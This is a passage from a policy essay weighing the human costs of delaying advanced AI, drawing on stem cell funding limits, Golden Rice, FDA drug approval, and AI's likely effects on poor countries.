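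In August 2001, President George W. Bush decided that the federal government would fund research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. (A cell line is a colony that keeps renewing itself in the laboratory.) He reasoned that the embryos used to create those lines were already dead, and that public money shouldn't encourage anyone to destroy more. Congress twice voted to relax the rule, and he vetoed both bills. Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

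The rule limited federal funding but did not ban the research. Companies and foreign laboratories could carry on, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. But the federal government was the largest funder of American medical research. Bush had said there were more than 60 existing stem cell lines, but only about 21 became available to scientists. Laboratories that also used newer lines had to keep that work separate from anything paid for with federal money, including microscopes.

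Advocates described the loss as enormous. In a 2000 article in *Science*, the patient advocate Daniel Perry counted more than 100 million Americans with conditions that stem cells might one day treat. During the 2004 election campaign, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, John Edwards, said that people like the paralysed actor Christopher Reeve would walk again if his party won. These claims describe how many people are ill and what they hope for, but the cost of the policy depends on how much it slowed the science and when the science would otherwise have led to a treatment.

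Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American research building on the first discoveries fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level expected without the policy, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, largely thanks to elite universities and scientists with partners abroad. If American laboratories would otherwise have done half of the world's work in the field, a shortfall of that size lasting two and a half years equals about six months of the whole field's output.

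Treatments were slow to arrive after the federal limits ended. The company Geron began the first human trial in October 2010, on people with spinal injuries, and dropped it a year later to save money. *Stem Cell–Derived, Fully Differentiated Islets for Type 1 Diabetes* (Reichman and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 diabetics who received a full dose of insulin-producing cells. A year later, ten of them no longer needed insulin, though they still had to take drugs to stop their immune systems attacking the new cells. Much of the underlying science came from the Harvard laboratory of Douglas Melton, the father of two diabetic children, who had created new embryonic cell lines with private money while the limits were in force.

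The policy therefore probably did little harm to the patients who campaigned against it. Reeve died in October 2004, and no funding decision made in 2001 could have had him walking by then. But if the policy delays a treatment that would have come in 2030 by six months, it will harm the people who need it then. Nobody could have identified them in 2001, when many were children or not yet born.

Supporters of the limits point to a discovery made during the wait. In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka, in Kyoto, added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells much like embryonic stem cells. A year later, Yamanaka's laboratory and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells, without destroying any embryos. Moral unease was part of the motivation. Yamanaka told the New York Times in 2007 that an embryo he once saw under a microscope had reminded him of his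 daughters. But he chose his candidate genes largely from those known to matter in embryonic stem cells, so he drew on the kind of research the limits discouraged. He also worked in Japan, where American funding rules didn't apply.

Eight years of argument did little to settle the moral disagreement over research on embryonic stem cells. In Gallup's yearly polls, the share of Americans who found the research morally acceptable rose from just over half in 2002 to just under 60 per cent in 2009. Reprogrammed cells gave scientists a way round the disagreement, and the policy ended because its opponents won an election.

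One proposal from those years came closer to deliberately waiting for people to settle their values. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), ten members of the President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, partly to give the public time to debate it. Seven others preferred to let the work go ahead under regulation. Congress never adopted the moratorium, and the polls give little reason to think four years would have been long enough to settle the question.

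### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999, scientists produced a prototype with two added genes that switched on production in the grain and turned it yellow. They hoped it would help children who eat little besides rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) report in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

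Two economists estimated the harm done in India by a ten-year delay to Golden Rice, which no country had approved for planting when they wrote. They began with an earlier study's estimate that India loses 2.3 million disability-adjusted life years annually to vitamin A deficiency. (This unit combines years lost to early death with years of illness, weighted by severity.) In the more pessimistic of that study's two scenarios, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them a year, or 9 per cent, which comes to 2.04 million over ten years. Discounting future years at 3 per cent reduces the loss to 1.42 million, the figure people usually quote.

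The figure is in life-years, not deaths, though early death and lasting eye damage make up about three quarters of it. It measures the loss from delaying the whole programme by ten years, and part of that loss comes after 2012, not all within the decade as the two economists suggest. They assume that farmers would have taken up the seeds gradually, so a launch in 2002 would have saved few life-years at first, and adoption under the delayed programme would still be catching up after 2012.

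Wesseler and Zilberman then ask why a government would turn down such a cheap benefit. They value a life-year at only $500 and still put the net gain from introducing the rice at $2.76 billion, against costs of about $20 million. A rational government would hesitate only if it feared some further cost that it could not undo. By waiting, it might find out whether the fear was justified. In their model, it should go ahead at once unless the feared cost is at least

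*G*\* = *N*(*μ* + (1 − *q*)*h*)/(*μ* + *h*).

Here *N* is the net gain, *μ* is the discount rate of about 3 per cent, *q* is the chance that the fear proves groundless, and 1/*h* is the expected wait for an answer. They set *q* at one half and the wait at ten years. The result is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for a decade. They call this the economic power of the opposition.

Wesseler and Zilberman inferred the $199 million rather than observing it. Because India did not introduce the rice, they reason that its government acted as if the danger were at least that large, and they hold campaigners responsible for the fear. The inference fails if farmers could not have planted the rice anyway. Others have nevertheless used the estimate to assign blame. *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion article in Scientific American, relies on the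 1.4 million life-years.

The model's account of tactics is more persuasive. Campaigners gain most by raising a new doubt shortly before a decision, because a government that expects an answer soon loses little by waiting for it.

Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, dispute the premise that Golden Rice was ready. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines received the seeds in 2001, began crossing the new trait into local varieties, and were running field trials by 2008. But after more than 14 years of work, their best strains still yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the trait, so farmers had little reason to switch. Stone had earlier argued, against the activists, that the rice deserved a chance. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically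 modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, he says it was still years from release after 24 years of research and breeding.

The crop's development supports him. The first version had 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, while later ones have up to 35, so a launch in 2002 would have given children a much weaker product.

*Activists played ‘no role’ in delaying Golden Rice’?* (2016), written by biotechnology advocates for the Genetic Literacy Project, argues that activists did contribute to the delay. Breeding problems are hard to separate from opposition, because strict rules also slow breeders down. For example, regulators prefer plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that engineers use as markers, and Wesseler and Zilberman note that removing these genes takes a lot of time and effort.

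Even so, Stone and Glover have the better argument about the first decade. The 2002 launch date was only an expectation, and the breeding record shows it was far too optimistic. If opposition caused two of the ten years of delay, the undiscounted loss due to it would fall from 2.04 million life-years to about 400,000, which is still a great deal of blindness and death.

The benefit per year is also uncertain. Wesseler and Zilberman cite a trial in which Golden Rice was as good a source of vitamin A for Chinese schoolchildren as pure beta-carotene in oil. The journal later retracted the trial because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper consent. Stone and Glover note that badly undernourished children might not convert the beta-carotene as well, and that little was known about how much of it would survive months of storage. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice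 and technology adoption theory*, add that many of the families most at risk don't grow rice, or are unlikely to adopt the varieties that carry the trait. Meanwhile, the Philippines greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

Since 2021, the cause of Golden Rice's delay has been easier to identify, at least in the Philippines. Regulators there approved the rice for food in December 2019 and for planting in July 2021 (USDA, *Philippines First in World to Approve Golden Rice for Propagation*, 2021). In April 2024, the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the planting permit after a challenge by 14 opponents, including Greenpeace. The judges cited "conflicting scientific views" and banned commercial planting until government agencies proved the rice safe (TRT World, *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*). That August, the court deleted one part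 of its order but kept the ban on the rice, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

PhilRice, the state institute that helped develop the rice, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. The ban was still in force in December 2025 while the court considered the case, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). That may have changed, because Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (June 2026) mentioned Supreme Court rulings on Golden Rice without describing them. Regulators approved another engineered rice, with extra iron and zinc, for planting in April 2026, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops. MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists that helped bring the case against Golden Rice, wants the government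 to suspend the iron-zinc rice too.

The appeal judges objected that there was no "full scientific certainty" about the rice. Nobody can provide that for any food, so the wait has no obvious end. Hanson had the same fear about the long reflection. MASIPAG's farmers, who were among those asking for the ban, have a stake in the outcome because they fear debt and the loss of their traditional seeds. But the children whom the rice might save from blindness, many of them under five, could not take part in the case.

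### New medicines

Before 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a set period. A law passed that year also required proof that the drug worked, and it ended automatic approval. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) asked whether the law had made patients better off. About 40 new drugs a year reached the market in the decade before the law, and only about 16 a year afterwards. From the earlier link between the size of the market and the number of new drugs, Peltzman predicted that there would still have been about 40 a year without the law.

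Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all prescription drugs. To check whether the drugs it kept off the market would have been useless, he looked at older drugs. If many of those were useless, doctors should have dropped them as they gained experience with them, and expert buyers such as hospitals should have avoided them from the start. He found little sign of either.

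Critics replied that new drugs were already becoming rarer before 1962, and did so in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, therefore compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States anyway, the American rules explain only a further halving.

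The pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and the United States drug by drug and found that British patients could often get new medicines years before Americans. He suggested that one heart drug, practolol, might save 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type did turn out to save lives among heart attack survivors. Americans therefore lost something by waiting for these drugs, but they were lucky to miss practolol, which critics of the FDA had used as an example of the harm done by delay.

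Thalidomide is the best-known case of caution preventing harm. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors there and in many other countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, and many died soon after birth. An American company applied to sell the drug in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of safety and had still not approved it when the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. The United States had about 17 affected births, from samples the company had given to doctors. Britain, with less than a third of the population, had several hundred affected children who survived infancy.

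Kelsey acted under the older safety law, so her success doesn't justify Congress's later requirement that drugs be proven effective. Her delay also worked only because other countries had not waited. During those 14 months, doctors learned of thalidomide's harm from injured children in Germany, Britain and Australia. If every country had held the drug back without testing it better, doctors would not have discovered the harm.

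From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees that let it hire more reviewers and review drugs faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. They put the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than 56,000. But Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, found more serious side effects among drugs that had gone through quicker reviews. Still, some of the old delay came from applications waiting for a reviewer, which added none of the knowledge about a drug that time in trials may provide.

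### Patients who wanted to take the risk

In the 1980s, people with AIDS usually died within a couple of years of diagnosis. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters, led by the group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand earlier access to experimental drugs. They argued that people who were dying anyway should judge for themselves whether an unproven drug was worth the risk. The FDA had already begun to loosen its rules, and it later let patients who couldn't join a trial take some drugs while the trial was still running. From 1992, it could also approve a drug for a serious illness on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer.

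*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives this argument a mathematical form. Regulators conventionally design trials so that a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The paper weighs the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, according to how deadly the disease is. The best figure was about 25 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and just over 1 per cent for prostate cancer. As with the launch of superintelligence, people with little time left should accept worse odds, and no single standard suits everyone. But a cancer clinic can offer different drugs to different patients, while a launch happens on the same date for everyone.

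Some of the AIDS activists later changed their minds about speed. In 1986, researchers stopped a trial of the first AIDS drug, AZT, in very sick patients ahead of schedule because 19 people on the placebo had died and only one on the drug had. Doctors then began giving AZT to infected people who still felt well. In 1993, the researchers running a large British and French trial, Concorde, reported that this early treatment had not helped people live longer.

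In 1994, the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a promising new drug, saquinavir, before approving it. Other AIDS groups were furious, as Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). The dispute was partly between patients who needed something at once and those who could wait to learn what worked. Once anyone can get a drug, few people will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so early access for some patients can leave later ones knowing less about whether the drug works.

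American courts have not recognised a right to take such risks. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a group founded by the father of a 21-year-old woman who had died of cancer argued that dying patients had a constitutional right of access to drugs that had passed only the first stage of testing. A federal appeals court disagreed. A 2018 law lets some patients ask companies for such drugs without the FDA's permission, though companies can still refuse.

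### How far the comparison goes

In all three cases, presidents, judges and officials made the decisions, and most of them stood to lose little from the delay. The people who waited were diabetics, poor children and people with untreated diseases. The decision-makers need not have been callous. When an official approves a drug like thalidomide, the victims and their parents know whom to blame, but people who die because she held back a good drug usually never learn that it would have saved them.

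AIDS patients were unusually well placed to organise against delays because they knew they were dying and many of them lived in the same few cities. The parents of malnourished children in rural India were much less able to organise. Yet even the reduced estimate of 400,000 life-years lost to the delay of Golden Rice is higher than the highest estimate of the life-years Americans gained from faster drug reviews. The amount of protest against a delay is therefore a poor guide to how many people it harms.

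The size of each loss is uncertain, mainly because people disagree about when the technology would otherwise have been ready. Golden Rice's supporters expected it on the market in 2002, but it didn't receive its first planting permit until 2021. Forecasts of what superintelligence could do for medicine may be wrong in the same way.

None of these technologies could have killed everyone. Companies withdrew thalidomide and practolol, and doctors learned from the injuries. Comparing lives lost through delay with lives lost through mistakes makes sense when survivors can correct the mistakes, but nobody could correct a launch that killed everyone. The three cases are therefore weak evidence against waiting for safety.

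Past delays are more relevant to a wait to settle values that begins once a launch is safe, and the stem cell limits are the closest match. Those limits applied only to one source of funding in one country, so scientists could look for private funds or foreign partners, and the field lost perhaps six months. Scientists would have neither option in a worldwide wait, and patients would probably lose much more from each year of it.

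## What delay would cost poor countries

If advanced AI would bring poor countries the growth they lack, they seem to have the most to lose from any delay. Most people in rich countries already have clean water, hospitals and pensions, and could wait for superintelligence in some comfort, unlike someone living on $1,000 a year. The World Bank press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, at a time when their average growth is the weakest in three decades.

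If a poor country's income per person starts at $1,000 and grows by 3 per cent a year, it will reach about $2,430 after 30 years. If AI raised growth to 8 per cent from the start, income would reach about $10,060 over the same period. If that rise in growth came ten years late, income would reach about $6,260, which is 38 per cent lower than without the delay.

The loss is 1 − (1.03/1.08)<sup>10</sup>, so it depends only on the two growth rates and the length of the delay. As long as growth stays at 8 per cent after the delay, the country remains 38 per cent poorer than it would have been, which puts it about six years behind. The gap is less than ten years because the country kept growing during the delay.

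This example assumes that AI would add five percentage points to growth, although only a few countries, including China and South Korea, have sustained growth close to 8 per cent for decades. It also assumes that growth would rise as soon as the technology existed, and that nobody would use the ten-year delay to help the country in other ways.

### The detachment window

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes a far bolder forecast in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The essay begins with Mali, where income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Industrial technology eventually reached Mali, but by then Britain had been growing faster for generations. Coefficient Giving expects AI to open a similar gap within a couple of decades, and calls the period in which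 the leading economies pull away the "detachment window".

Its model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by either machines or people. If *f* is the share of tasks that machines do, *K* the stock of machines and *L* the number of workers, output is

*Y* = (*K*/*f*)<sup>*f*</sup> (*L*/(1 − *f*))<sup>1 − *f*</sup>.

A country can build machines much faster than it can raise workers, so growth speeds up as *f*, the share of tasks that machines do, rises. When machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, doubling their number raises output by only about 32 per cent, because there are still too few people for the other tasks. When they do 90 per cent, doubling their number raises output by 87 per cent.

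Coefficient Giving assumes that *f* follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. The whole rise takes 15 years in the leading economies, which here include China. According to a version of the essay on the blog ChatGDP, this is a guess between five years, if the whole economy changed as fast as software, and 30, if AI spread as slowly as earlier technologies. The growth rate under full automation, 18 per cent a year, comes from a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

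Poor countries follow the same curve ten years later. They have less office work for AI to take over, they pay more to borrow, and they often lack reliable power and experienced managers. Low wages also make machines a poor investment. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. If the cost of robots halved every three years, it would take about 14 years for a robot to become cheaper than the worker in Lilongwe.

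The model calculates the lag in the same way, multiplying the time machines take to halve in cost by the number of halvings needed to cancel out a country's disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage takes just over three halvings, or ten years. Historical evidence gives some support for a lag of that length. Coefficient Giving cites research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that computers, mobile phones and the internet reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones. They also found a widening gap in how heavily countries use a technology once they have it.

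The model covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. Coefficient Giving estimates the total loss at $1.2 quadrillion, more than ten times what the world now produces in a year. Shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion, equivalent to saving 115 million lives.

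The 115 million lives are a measure of lost income, not deaths, so adding them to Bostrom's count of deaths would be a mistake. Coefficient Giving gives a fixed value to raising one person's income by 1 per cent for a year, and its figures imply that about 6,600 such rises are worth as much as saving one life.

### What the model implies about waiting

Coefficient Giving measures the harm from the lag and doesn't discuss a worldwide wait, but its model applies to both. A poor country's growth takes off once AI has arrived and the lag has passed, so delaying AI everywhere by a year postpones the take-off as much as adding a year to the lag would. On these figures, a year's wait would cost developing countries somewhat less than $42.6 trillion, because each extra year of lag adds a smaller loss than the one before.

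By the same reasoning, poor countries would lose nothing from a wait if it shortened their lag by the same number of years. If AI came five years late but the lag fell from ten years to five, their growth would take off in the same year as it would have without the delay. To halve the lag, a country would have to cut its disadvantage from tenfold to about threefold. Cheaper loans and reliable electricity would help, but part of the disadvantage is low wages, which rise mainly through the growth the country is waiting for.

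All these estimates depend heavily on the assumption of 18 per cent growth. Ten years of growth at 16 points above normal would produce roughly the fivefold difference in income. Coefficient Giving mentions that AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect growth of about 5 per cent in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. If full automation raised growth only to that rate, a ten-year lag would leave incomes about a quarter lower instead of four fifths lower.

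The model also depends on robots being able to do most physical work, from cooking to construction. Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument matters much less if they can't, since poor countries could then specialise in work that machines couldn't do. AI has so far advanced much faster at office work than at physical work, and it would be rash to assume that robots will catch up within 15 years.

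Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, thinks the model is too optimistic about poor countries. Much of the world still lacks reliable electricity, so some countries may never complete the curve. Coefficient Giving accepts that he may be right and says this would strengthen its case for helping them. But it would also weaken the objection to waiting, because a delay can't deprive a country of growth it would never have had.

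The harm also depends on what happens after the window. If the faster growth continues, a country that starts late stays behind where it would have been, as in the $1,000 example. If the boost is temporary, the country eventually reaches the income it would have had without the delay, and loses only what it could have earned in the meantime. For someone who is 60 when the wait begins, that loss may still be most of the benefit she could have hoped for.

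### How much growth poor countries could expect

Other economists expect much less. In the most optimistic scenario in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, AI raises growth in developing countries from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year during the 2020s. In an International Monetary Fund scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, which Coefficient Giving cites, AI adds about 4 per cent to output over ten years. The table shows how much income a ten-year delay would cost if these effects on growth lasted.

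| Forecast | Growth without AI | Growth with AI | Income lost through a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $1,000 example | 3% | 8% | 38% |
| World Bank, developing countries | 4.1% | 4.9% | 7% |
| World Bank, advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% | 21% |
| IMF, sub-Saharan Africa | 3% (assumed) | 3.4% | 4% |

The World Bank's figures cast doubt on the claim that poor countries have the most to lose from delay, since rich countries would lose three times as large a share of their income. Which loss is worse depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If losing 10 per cent of income hurts everyone equally, the rich lose more. If the value of an extra dollar falls twice as fast as that implies (*η* = 2 in Ramsey's formula), losing 7 per cent hurts someone on $4,000 more than losing 21 per cent hurts someone on $50,000.

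These forecasts treat AI as a technology like steam or electricity, so they are a poor guide to what superintelligence might do. But they show why the benefits of AI tend to go to countries that are already rich. According to the World Bank, AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. People in poor countries also use AI less than their jobs would allow. In April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, but only 0.7 per cent in low-income countries did. That is a 36-fold difference, although the share of jobs suited to AI differs only about threefold.

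An essay on the blog Under Development argues that AI needs many things poor countries don't have, so they can't count on leapfrogging to it as many did to mobile phones without ever having had landlines. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and the cheapest device that can use the internet costs the region's poorest fifth about a month's income. AI also works badly on people unlike those in its training data. A skin-disease app was right about 70 per cent of the time on its developers' own data, but when researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its five best guesses included the right diagnosis only 17 per cent of the time.

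*Under Development* argues that AI's usefulness may not be enough to make investors pay for the missing electricity, because electricity has been useful for 140 years and hundreds of millions of Africans still don't have it. An investor who removes one obstacle also gains little while several others remain. For example, an AI system that finds breast cancer early won't save many patients where chemotherapy is unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare.

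This is convincing about present AI, but less so about superintelligence, which might design cheaper power stations and run the factories that built them. Under Development answers that AI able to work without people wouldn't need local workers, so the profits would go to its owners abroad. That is probably true of the profits, but a family in Malawi could still gain a great deal from cheap medicine made by a foreign company, just as people gained from mobile phones that their countries didn't make.

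*What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, helps to separate benefits of this kind from growth. It considers three explanations for why countries stay poor: geography, institutions and trade. AI looks most useful against the problems of geography, such as tropical disease, heat and poor soil. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12 per cent of the global disease burden but attract less than 1 per cent of research spending, and AI could shorten the search for drugs and vaccines.

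Such drugs might save many lives without making the countries much richer. Rethink Priorities gives the example of M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone. It reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that it made the economy more productive is much weaker. So even someone who expects little growth from AI should count the patients who would go without treatment during a delay. But the drugs would be developed only if somebody paid for them, because companies using AI would still prefer to work on diseases whose sufferers have money.

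### Vaccines that arrived without reaching everyone

The COVID-19 vaccines show how long poor people can wait for a medicine that already exists. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020. The World Health Organization wanted every country to vaccinate 40 per cent of its people by the end of 2021. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that vaccines would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths in their first year if every country had met that target. In low-income countries, it estimates, they would have prevented more than twice as many deaths as they did.

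Rich countries had bought most of the early Covid vaccine doses. India, a main supplier to poorer countries, held back exports in 2021 when its own epidemic surged. The countries that used the vaccines needed refrigerators and nurses, but not a new power grid or factories. AI-driven growth would need much more, so it would probably reach poor countries more than a year or two after rich ones.

Yet a later vaccine would also have been terrible for poorer countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. About 7.5 million of those deaths were prevented in the mostly poorer countries eligible for subsidised doses from COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme. If scientists had needed another year to make a vaccine, many of those people would have died, however fairly governments had planned to share it. Few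 poor countries keep good records of deaths, so all these estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that when a vaccine arrives and how it is shared both matter a great deal.

### How haste could hurt the poor

Poor countries have most reliably become rich by moving farm workers into factories that export cheap goods. Rethink Priorities explains that manufacturing productivity tends to catch up with that of the leading countries even where institutions are weak. But companies build factories in poor countries largely because wages there are low, and cheap robots would take away that advantage.

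The Center for Global Development's blog post *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, which uses figures from 2023 and 2024, cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60 per cent of garment jobs in Bangladesh by 2030. That timeline now looks far too fast. The post also warns more broadly that AI threatens export services, which some economists had hoped would replace manufacturing as a way out of poverty. Call centres and similar businesses employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, according to the World Bank. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025. But the evidence is mixed, and some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive.

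Poor countries also have less to offer people who lose their jobs. The Center for Global Development points out that Germany can pay and retrain its unemployed, while many poorer governments have neither the money nor the programmes to do so. A delay would give them time to build such programmes and give some countries another ten years of factory growth. But it wouldn't let countries rely on manufacturing to develop indefinitely. Rethink Priorities notes that factories were already employing fewer people before AI, and a country that had barely begun to industrialise might not get far in a decade.

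The political dangers may be more lasting. In many countries, rulers gradually gave people schools and rights partly because they needed productive workers. Rethink Priorities fears that automation would remove that reason and that AI surveillance would make protest riskier. Demand for the minerals used in AI hardware could also enrich bad governments. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, for example, revenue from a boom in rare-earth mining helped finance the military regime. In a country with fair courts and competent officials, AI might instead help collect taxes and catch fraud.

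Weak institutions also make accidents and attacks harder to survive. If criminals used AI to shut down a hospital's computers, a rich country could send engineers within hours, while a country with few such engineers might need weeks. Governments and companies that decide when to release an AI system usually think about their own countries' defences, so a release date that is safe enough for Britain might be too early for Malawi.

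If the danger is that AI would kill everyone, people in poor countries face it as much as anyone else. If AI would add less than a percentage point to their growth, as the World Bank expects, they have reason to want safety first. They would have more reason to accept the danger and want speed if AI would cure their diseases and make them many times richer.

### Which kinds of waiting would deprive poor countries

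A halt to developing more advanced AI would take away the largest possible gains, including new drugs for tropical diseases and whatever part of Coefficient Giving's forecast came true. Existing tools would stay in use, and many of those have barely reached the poor. In Ghana, an AI tutor teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week for eight months gave pupils nearly a year's extra learning, at about $5 per pupil. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of medical images allowed nearly 40 per cent more patients to be screened each day for an eye disease caused by diabetes.

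A ban on wide use would be worse if it covered tools like these, because pupils and patients would lose something they already had. A ban on only the most powerful systems would do much less immediate harm, but it would be unfair if the owners exempted approved customers, most of them presumably in rich countries. Those customers would hardly wait, while everyone else fell further behind them. Rethink Priorities wants researchers to study whether access could instead depend on how governments promise to use AI, though it worries that companies or foreign powers could use such deals as leverage.

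Postponing only irreversible decisions would hardly slow growth in poor countries, and it might protect them. Coefficient Giving raises the possibility that whoever is ahead at the end of the detachment window will write the rules for everyone afterwards. If governments settled a permanent world constitution or divided up space during that window, more than five billion people would have to bargain while they were poorest relative to the leading powers. They would have more bargaining power if everybody waited until they had caught up. The narrow wait that MacAskill and Ord favour could therefore suit poor countries well, provided it didn't also delay AI's medical and economic benefits.

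Waiting until a system is safe would at least protect poor countries too, and their governments could use the time to prepare for the technology. These countries would have much more reason to resent a wait that kept a safe system out of use until humanity settled its values, because they would lose growth and medicine without becoming any safer.

Some of that preparation is worthwhile whatever happens with AI. Under Mission 300, the World Bank and its partners aim to connect 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa to electricity by 2030, half the number who now lack it. These people will want light and refrigeration even if superintelligence never arrives. Donors can also pay for vaccines and clinics that are known to work. They have less reason to trust many AI tools, because the World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health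 or on the quality or efficiency of care. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses helped only owners who were already doing well.

Migration takes people to the electricity, machines and working courts that their own countries lack. In the $1,000 example, a worker would need her income to rise by about 60 per cent to make up for the ten-year delay. People who move from a very poor country to a rich one often earn several times what they did at home. A rich country that asked the world to wait could therefore compensate some of the people harmed by the delay by giving them visas. It should not give visas only to doctors and engineers, because many sub-Saharan countries already lose a large share of their graduates and will need them to put AI to use when it comes.

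## Who wants to wait, according to surveys and public appeals

When we compare countries, polls from 2025 and 2026 give a little support to the charge that waiting for advanced AI is a luxury for the wealthy and secure. They give very little when we compare people within a country. The charge is easy to infer from Bostrom's account of people's interests, in which the old, the sick and the poor would be in the greatest hurry for advanced AI if people wanted only what was best for themselves.

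### Rich and poor countries

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 within it. The table shows seven of the countries. The last column is the remainder after the other three.

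| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Nine of the 25 countries are middle-income by the World Bank's definition, and the rest are rich. In the median middle-income country, 31 per cent of people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 36 per cent in the median rich one. The share who were mainly excited was about 16 per cent in both groups. Rich countries differed from each other far more than the two groups did, as South Korea and the United States show.

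Some of the low concern in India and Nigeria reflects a lack of opinion. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer, and fewer than half had heard or read anything about AI. Among the Indians who answered, 26 per cent were mainly concerned and 22 per cent mainly excited. They were more hopeful than people in most rich countries, but this is not strong demand to move quickly.

The polling company Ipsos gets more optimistic answers. In its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Yet Brazil is among the five most worried countries in Pew's survey. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ipsos polls people online, so where many people lack internet access, it mostly reaches urban, educated and better-off people. Pew interviewed people face to face in Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria.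 Poushter and colleagues also found that people who are online almost constantly are more excited about AI than others. Ipsos therefore probably overstates how hopeful the poor are.

The Ipsos survey is more reliable for trends than for levels, because its method has the same bias each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the share of respondents who said AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many of 30 countries between 2022 and 2025.

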